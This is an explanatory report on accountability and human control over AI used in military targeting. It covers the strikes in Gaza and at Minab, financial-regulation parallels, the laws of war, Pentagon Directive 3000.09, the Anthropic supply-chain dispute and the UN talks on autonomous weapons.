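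Using AI sometimes does little to obscure who made a decision. In late 2023 Israel used an experimental AI audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. According to press reports cited by Scharf and Bazzy, the military approved a strike despite internal warnings that it would have to destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. This seems to be one of the clearer cases, although Scharf and Bazzy think it shows how AI complicates accountability. The tool supplied a location, and people who had been warned about the likely damage chose to attack. A court would have to decide whether the expected civilian deaths were excessive compared with the military gain, as it would if a human informant had supplied the location.

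A reported rule allowed officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer whom Scharf and Bazzy quote, says a military cannot set one tolerable number of civilian deaths for a whole category of targets and call every such strike proportionate. If the rule existed, whoever issued it made a deliberate choice, which an investigator could also trace.

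### What states owe

A state is responsible for its armed forces' violations of international law even if no individual is at fault. This avoids much of the responsibility gap, because nobody has to prove what a particular officer intended. The state may still deny that it broke the law. Just Security notes that the United States considers an attack lawful if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military.

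Enforcement is the main weakness. Iran won its $61.8 million settlement for the airliner shot down by the *Vincennes* after suing the United States at the International Court of Justice. One of the treaties it relied on ended in 2019, after the United States withdrew, and the court cannot normally hear a case against a state that has not consented.

Compensation also doesn't fully meet Sparrow's demand, because he argues that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why. States do have a separate duty to investigate, and according to Just Security, a credible allegation is enough to trigger it.

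### How finance avoids the question of intent

The SEC only had to show that Knight Capital lacked reasonably designed controls. It didn't have to prove that anyone at the firm meant to cause harm, or decide whether the technician who missed a server was more at fault than the programmers who had left old code on it. Unlike strict liability, which would make a firm pay for any harm however careful it had been, the rule allows for a freak failure at a broker with good controls. A broker with bad controls breaks the rule even if nothing goes wrong. The military equivalent would be a penalty for running a targeting database without checking how old its entries are, whether or not anyone had died.

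Regulators can pursue individuals too. Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager for each main area of their business. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can penalize the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a botched computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. Abarca had not done enough to check a supplier's assurances that it was ready. Commanders who rely on a contractor's accuracy figures are in a similar position.

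Retail customers get less protection. Brokers generally treat an order from a customer's AI agent as the customer's own, so the customer bears the loss if the agent misreads an instruction. That is reasonable when someone knowingly gives an agent $500 to experiment with, but harder to defend when the customer has been led to expect a reliable assistant, because the customer usually understands the agent less well than the companies that supplied it. The customer can then become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the failure of a product that other people designed.

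Customers may also have to answer to regulators. British rules generally bar senior executives from trading their company's shares in the period before it publishes its results, and require them to report their trades. Mondaq cites András Sebők, a former Wizz Air executive whom the FCA fined £123,500 in 2024 for breaking such rules, in a case that did not involve AI. An executive whose AI agent sold shares during this period could face the same penalty. Mondaq notes that if an executive has given real discretion to an independent person, the decision may no longer be the executive's. A language model probably would not count as such a person.

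A Singapore case shows how a court can decide what a trader knew when a program made the trade. In 2017 a technical failure at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led a trading firm's program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, the firm sued, and Quoine lost its final appeal in 2020. The court had to decide whether the firm had known that the buyers were making a mistake. No person had been aware of the trades when they happened, so the court looked at what the programmer had known and expected when writing the program. This method works for a program that does what its programmer wrote. If a language model sets the price itself, there may be no programmer whose expectations explain the trade, which is the problem Matthias described.

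### Who has answered so far

| Case | Consequences for the institution | Consequences for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Minab | A UN finding of a probable war crime; the American inquiry is unpublished | None made public |
| Strikes in Gaza nominated by software | The army rejects most of the allegations | No known trial over such a strike |
| Knight | A $12 million penalty, on top of its $460 million loss | The SEC charged only the firm |
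| Citigroup | Fines of £61.6 million, on top of its $48 million loss | No public penalty |

The ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defense minister, Yoav Gallant, in November 2024. The court's announcement dealt mainly with starvation and the denial of aid, and did not mention targeting software. The Israeli army dismissed two officers in April 2024 over mistaken drone strikes that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers, so it can identify responsible people when it investigates quickly.

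It is still early to compare Minab with the financial cases. The SEC took more than 14 months to penalize Knight, and British regulators took two years to fine Citigroup. By the end of November, only nine months had passed since the Minab strike. But the SEC and the FCA had the power to demand a firm's records and publish what they found, while the Pentagon is investigating itself and can keep the result secret.

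The financial cases did not lead to public penalties for individuals either, even though regulators had the power to impose them. Even without a regulator, trading firms also have a strong incentive to be careful, because they usually lose money on their own mistakes. In an air campaign, mistakes mostly harm the people being bombed.

### What an inquiry would need

Regulators could reconstruct the accidents at Knight and Citigroup almost minute by minute because the firms' computers had kept records. An inquiry into a strike would need similar detail:

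| Question | Record that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the system know? | A copy of the target's file as it was at the time, with the age and source of each item |
| What did the software do? | Its version and settings, the score and threshold, and its exact output |
| What did each reviewer see? | The screen or document, with the times it was opened and approved |
| Why did the reviewer approve? | A short reason that names the evidence the reviewer checked |
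| Who shaped the decision earlier? | Changes to thresholds, staffing, deadlines and limits on civilian harm, with names |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | Warnings, later intelligence and messages up to the moment of impact |

The last question matters at Minab because missiles struck the school more than once. Just Security asks whether anyone checked the effect of the first strike before releasing the later missiles, or whether the whole sequence was fixed in advance.

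Copies of the data and model output made at the time are essential, because staff may correct a database after a strike, and a language model may answer the same question differently the next day. At an assumed 10 megabytes per target, the records of 1,000 strikes would fit on a cheap memory stick. Getting reviewers to write honest reasons is harder. If they can paste in a standard sentence or let software draft one, the record will show only that they filled in the box.

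DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI can make decisions easier to trace than human judgment, which has always been opaque under stress. Software can record the information it processed and the options it rejected. This is a good argument for keeping logs, but logs help only if investigators can see them. They can also be unfair if they record every click by a junior officer and none of the choices by generals and designers.

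Trading again offers a model, since European firms' transaction reports must identify the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision. NOTUS reports that a Senate defense bill would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. Such a rule might not cover a targeting program like Maven, because it is not itself a weapon.

### Strict liability, shifted burdens and named officers

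Some lawyers want strict liability for war crimes that involve AI. Scharf and Bazzy reject this, and they are right about criminal punishment, because strict liability would imprison people who had done nothing wrong. Sparrow worried about this unfairness to commanders. Strict liability makes more sense as a duty on states to pay compensation. A 1972 treaty already requires a state that launches a space object to pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, regardless of fault. The Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after one of its nuclear-powered satellites broke up over Canadian territory in 1978.

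A similar duty for misidentified targets would give armed forces a financial reason to check. At an assumed $100 an hour, a ten-minute check of every target on a list of 1,000 would cost about $17,000. If a state owed $100,000 for each wrongful death, the checks would pay for themselves by preventing one death for every six lists. Governments would probably resist a treaty imposing this duty, since it would invite a claim after almost every disputed strike.

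In *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, Cho (2026) proposes keeping the requirement of fault but shifting the burden of proof to people with superior responsibility. This would help because commanders have access to records that prosecutors and victims lack. But the Rome Statute gives defendants the right not to have the burden of proof reversed, so the ICC could hardly adopt this proposal without a change to the treaty. A 2013 British law would similarly have made senior bankers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament moved the burden back to the regulators before the rule took effect. Shifting the burden is easier to justify when the penalty is a fine or the loss of a command instead of prison.

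Naming accountable officers in advance is probably the most practical of these proposals. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends "meaningful human accountability" for such tools. A force could make one officer responsible for keeping a target database current, another for testing the software and setting its threshold, and a third for the decision to use it in a particular campaign. After a wrong strike, investigators would know whom to question first. If such officers had been named, the people who knew about the 2019 note on the school in Minab would also have known which officer to send it to.

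The officer responsible for the database would need the staff to check it and the authority to remove any target that nobody had reviewed recently, even on the first day of a war. Without both, the officer would only be a more senior person to blame for errors they could not prevent.

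## What rules require of human control over weapons

Naming responsible officers in advance helps only if the rules make clear what they must do before an attack. No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, and neither the law of war nor American policy expressly requires a person to approve every strike. The law of war requires attackers to check their targets and weigh the likely harm to civilians. American policy mainly regulates how officials approve new types of weapon and largely does not cover software that only nominates targets.

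### What the law of war asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Most of the detailed rules on attacks are in a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but most of these rules bind them as customary law.

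The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, on civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and on military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A naval building that became a school years ago fails that test, regardless of how a database lists it. When in doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian, but the protocol sets no threshold for how much doubt is enough. An officer who knows that one name in ten on a list is wrong has some reason to doubt every name until someone checks it further.

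The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, so an attack can be lawful even if it turns out worse than anyone foresaw. Software can estimate that a bomb will probably kill six civilians, but there is no formula for how many civilian lives the military advantage of destroying a radar station would justify.

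The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so better technology can make the duty stricter. A force with software that can compare 1,000 targets with recent maps in an hour will find it hard to argue that such a check was not feasible.

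The protocol also requires a state that adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to first determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. "Method of warfare" is arguably broad enough to cover targeting software, because such software changes how a force attacks. But the protocol does not prescribe how to carry out the review, and states rarely publish the results. A review can also establish only that lawful use is possible, not that a particular use will be lawful.

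### Whether the law implies a human decision

The protocol places the main precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which the ICRC takes to mean people. The Pentagon's law of war manual also places the duties on people, not weapons, but concludes that a weapon therefore does not have to make legal judgments, which a commander can make before launch. The ICRC doubts that this always works, because the effects of an autonomous weapon are hard to predict and limit. The UN human rights office has also questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, Anews reports.

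Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive can depend on what counts as a single attack. A commander might send drones to destroy ten enemy tanks wherever they find them in a district. Nine of the tanks might be in empty fields and the tenth beside a market, where a strike would kill 40 civilians. If the whole mission is one attack, the expected harm is 40 deaths for ten tanks, or four per tank, which the commander might consider acceptable. If each strike is a separate attack, 40 deaths for the one tank beside the market would very probably be excessive, and a person who looked at that tank would be likely to refuse to strike it.

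The law is unclear on which view is right, so it is hard to derive a general duty to approve every strike from it. But the commander needs to know enough about the area and the likely targets to make an honest judgment about them. A ship's captain far from other traffic can do that easily when switching on an automatic gun against missiles. In a city, a judgment made an hour before launch is much less reliable, because a bus may pull up beside the target a minute later. The duty to cancel an attack is also of little use once nobody can call the weapon back.

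### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

Directive 3000.09, the main American policy, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the phrase means that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The directive does not require a human in the loop, because once a person has assessed the surroundings and decided to deploy the weapon, it can operate by itself.

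A flexible standard allows for guns like the C-RAM, which would be useless if a person had to approve each shot. But it is hard to say what would violate such a standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons. Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

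The directive does impose an approval procedure. A hypothetical drone might search ten square kilometers for one model of enemy tank and attack any it finds. Before formal development could begin, three officials would have to approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They would have to verify that the design allows for human judgment, keeps the drone within the intended area and time, and accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. They would also need to see a preliminary legal review and a testing plan.

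The military needs a second approval before it can field the drone, and for this one the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research official. The developers must have tested the drone in realistic conditions, including against the tricks an enemy might use, and shown that they can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators must have access to training that explains the drone's limits, and a full legal review must be complete.

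The Army would need new approvals to send the drone after trucks as well, or to use it in a city instead of open country, if the change was substantial. The same applies if a software update makes a piloted drone autonomous. However, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both rounds of approval in cases of urgent military need.

The directive sets no maximum error rate. The Department of Defense wants the risk of unintended attacks reduced to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still achieves its mission, and the reviewing officials decide what is acceptable. Outsiders can't easily check how strict they are. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. A later law requires an annual report to Congress through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

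### Four kinds of weapon that skip the senior review

The directive exempts four groups of weapons from both rounds of approval. The examples here are illustrations and do not come from the directive:

| Exempt weapons | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected | A drone that flies the last stretch to a truck its pilot has chosen |
| Supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or ships with people in them against urgent or massed attacks, by engaging materiel | A Patriot battery in automatic mode |
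| Supervised weapons that defend deployed robotic vehicles or vessels, by engaging materiel | A gun on an uncrewed boat that shoots down drones |
| Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | A microwave device that stops engines |

Exempt weapons must still go through testing, a legal review and the ordinary purchasing process. The second and third exemptions are sensible for shooting down rockets and drones, since "materiel" means equipment rather than people. But aircraft are also equipment, and Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets in 2003, killing the three people inside.

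These two exemptions also depend on real supervision. The directive's definition requires that an operator be able to stop the weapon "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a single wrong shot counts as unacceptable damage, an operator with half a second to veto a shot probably doesn't meet that test.

### Why software that nominates targets falls outside

The directive covers only weapon systems, so the Pentagon can presumably adopt software like Maven, or connect a new model to it, without asking the three officials.

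The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly enough to include equipment that a weapon needs in order to work, so Maven might count as part of one. It would then have to meet the directive's requirements for realistic testing and a legal review. It would probably still be exempt from the senior review, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritizing selected targets among their functions.

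The directive's procedure for autonomous weapons would not have applied to the Minab strike, because Maven only recommended the site and the missiles attacked only what someone had selected. The strike also fits poorly under the directive's term "unintended engagement", which covers force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. Whoever approved the strike seems to have meant to hit the building, though not a school full of children.

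The Pentagon describes its policy as stricter than the text supports. An official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may accurately describe how American forces have used such weapons. But the directive permits autonomous weapons and requires two rounds of approval for them, and there would be little need for those approvals if a person had to approve every attack.

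### A revision that was due in September

The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. No revised version seems to have become public by early December. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the defense committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but not to tell the public.

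The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the new version will require. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability here means the ability to monitor and correct a system, which describes a human on the loop. The memorandum does not mention the existing standard of appropriate human judgment. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the Pentagon would change its policy without thinking through the consequences.

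In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine for choosing targets, which suggests that military planners expect to give AI a larger role. The doctrine is unpublished, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy. According to Bloomberg's story, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine says humans initiate actions in current practice and envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns that relying exclusively on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

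This doctrine covers the whole process of choosing targets, including the software the directive leaves out. But the passage is in a chapter about the future and does not authorize anything yet. When Bloomberg asked about it, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth signed an AI strategy on 9 January in which the Department of War (2026), the administration's other name for the Pentagon, set out to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy instructs staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One of its seven flagship projects is to develop AI agents for military decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

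The strategy also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive the approvals it requires for autonomous weapons, even without the urgent military need that the directive's own waiver requires. The strategy does not mention the directive, and there is no public sign that the board has waived these approvals.

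The most disputed part of the strategy orders officials to add "any lawful use" language to all contracts for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of supplier limits on lawful military applications. A company that signs such a contract can't forbid a use that the law allows.

That leaves few limits on autonomous weapons. No American statute bans them, and the government can rewrite or waive the directive by itself. A supplier that considers its model too unreliable to choose targets would have to rely on the military to reach the same conclusion.

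### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused those terms for Claude. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. That September, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic says in its court filings that it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

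The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defense, but that today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. He also accepted that the military, not private firms, must make operational decisions. He said the company's two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and would not involve it in particular operations.

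The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any such say. If Anthropic could rule out a lawful use, a tool that commanders depended on might not work during an operation. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials became more worried about this after Anthropic asked how the military had been using Claude. The White House memorandum later addressed this concern by directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military relies on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

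Both concerns are reasonable. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how the country fights, and a commander can't plan around a tool that may refuse to work. But the Pentagon does not publicly dispute that weapons must be reliable, and its own directive requires extensive tests. If Amodei is right about today's models, an autonomous weapon that ran on Claude ought to fail those tests, so the restriction would matter mainly if officials loosened or waived them. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other leading AI model in an autonomous weapon.

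The restriction would have done less for human control than the dispute suggests. It covered the same weapons as the directive, those that attack by themselves, and Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in Maven. The company's limits would still allow a model to rank targets for an officer who approves them in seconds. Other companies also supply the Pentagon, so one firm's refusal can't keep AI out of weapons.

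### Where the court cases stand

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The designations barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Such labels had traditionally applied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

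One of the laws defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August a federal court in California threw out the designation under that law because openly enforcing contract terms does not meet the definition, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judge also found that the government violated the company's right to free speech.

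The other law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not such a risk under the law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

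AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading they all manipulate their products, and the government could choose which to exclude. The court answered that the Pentagon must also have reasonable grounds to consider the product a risk, and found that it did.

Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the designation was retaliation for its public stance on AI safety, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had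 reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided on the request by early December, so the September ruling still stands, as does the California one. Neither ruling settles how much human control a weapon needs, because both cases are about procurement law and free speech.

### What auditors found in ten projects

A policy on paper also depends on staff who know about it and apply it. In a report of 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way at the Pentagon. They included tools that identify targets on the battlefield, process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. The auditors surveyed one official from each project about six principles for "responsible AI" that the Pentagon had set out in a 2021 memo.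 KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 of 10 |
| Officials who said the project's requirements were not aligned with the principles | 4 of 10 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project after deployment | 3 of 10 |
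| Filled posts in the Pentagon's responsible AI office, as of February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

A team that has found risks can address them, so the first result is not bad in itself. The third is more worrying because a mistake like Minab's outdated record can stay hidden until somebody looks for it again.

Ten projects are too few to say much about the other 290 or so. Even if the auditors had picked them at random, a result of 4 out of 10 would be consistent with anything from about 12 to 74 percent of all projects. Some of the ten were also at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The staffing figure does not depend on the sample, and according to the report, the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the empty posts.

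Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the principles are in a memo, not a binding instruction. A project that ignores them may therefore not break any rule. If the project is a weapon, the directive still requires a monitoring plan.

### What Congress might add

A Senate committee wants to turn much of the directive into law, which would stop the Pentagon from changing or waiving it alone. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the defense bill that the committee approved in June. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but makes it more specific by requiring that people be able to supervise a system, step in or shut it off, and take manual control if it fails. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central database would track failures and near misses. The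 bill would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

Unlike the directive, the bill would cover more than weapons. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, which should cover software like Maven. The bill doesn't define how much judgment is appropriate, so an officer who approved each target in 20 seconds might still comply. The records it requires would at least let investigators detect such quick approvals.

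The bill would still allow autonomous weapons. The committee endorsed them and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill relies on the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to check that they work, but the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive and leave more of the detail to the department. In the summer, Liang thought the Senate text's chances were uncertain.

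### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding. The talks concern autonomous weapons, not software that proposes targets for a person to approve, so the resulting rules could have the same gap as the American directive. A state could then avoid the rules by having an officer approve the targets, however little the officer checked. Negotiators could close the gap by requiring meaningful review of AI-generated targets, but they would have to agree on what counts as meaningful.

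A review conference that ended early on 21 November had to decide what to do with the text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on one. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

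As a compromise, the conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the compromise a missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

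Nakamitsu's description is accurate but incomplete. The group now has a mandate to write an instrument, not just discuss one, but the obstacle that blocked the seven-country plan remains. The United States and Russia have long argued that existing law is sufficient, and either can block a binding protocol again in 2028. A ban would also be hard to verify because, unlike missiles, which inspectors can count, autonomous drones may differ from piloted ones only in their software.

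Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the consensus system. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Governments took a similar route when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China. Those treaties discouraged many countries from using the weapons but did not bind the largest military powers. In 2025, five European countries that border Russia decided to leave the mine treaty. States that feared an attack by autonomous drones might also leave a treaty that restricted autonomous weapons.

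### Britain and the European Union

America's allies use different phrases for human control. According to The Cove, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in Geneva in September 2025. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Britain's military rules on AI, issued in November 2024, require "appropriate human oversight", while a broader policy paper refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement".

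If a rule requires "meaningful" human involvement, people can at least ask whether an operator understood the target and could have refused. The word "appropriate" gives a government more room to decide that very little involvement is enough. Britain's policy paper uses both words, so the British position could be close to the American one in practice.

The British government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged it to adopt a working definition of these weapons, since without one nobody can tell whether it is keeping its word. To speed up targeting, the government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" by 2027. The web would connect sensors to weapons, so that a ship or satellite could spot a target and an aircraft or drone could attack it soon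 afterward. This would be consistent with the government's position on autonomous weapons as long as a person approves each attack, but that person might have much less time to decide.

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed general law on AI, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. According to its preamble, this is because member states are responsible for their own security and international law is the better framework for military AI. If an army later lent such a system to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the act would apply to that use.

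Some of the act's civilian rules are much more specific about human review than any of the military rules. For software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, the act generally forbids an organization to act on a match until two qualified people have separately confirmed it. European or national law can lift this requirement for the police and border authorities. The act already exempts an army that uses the same software to find someone to attack.
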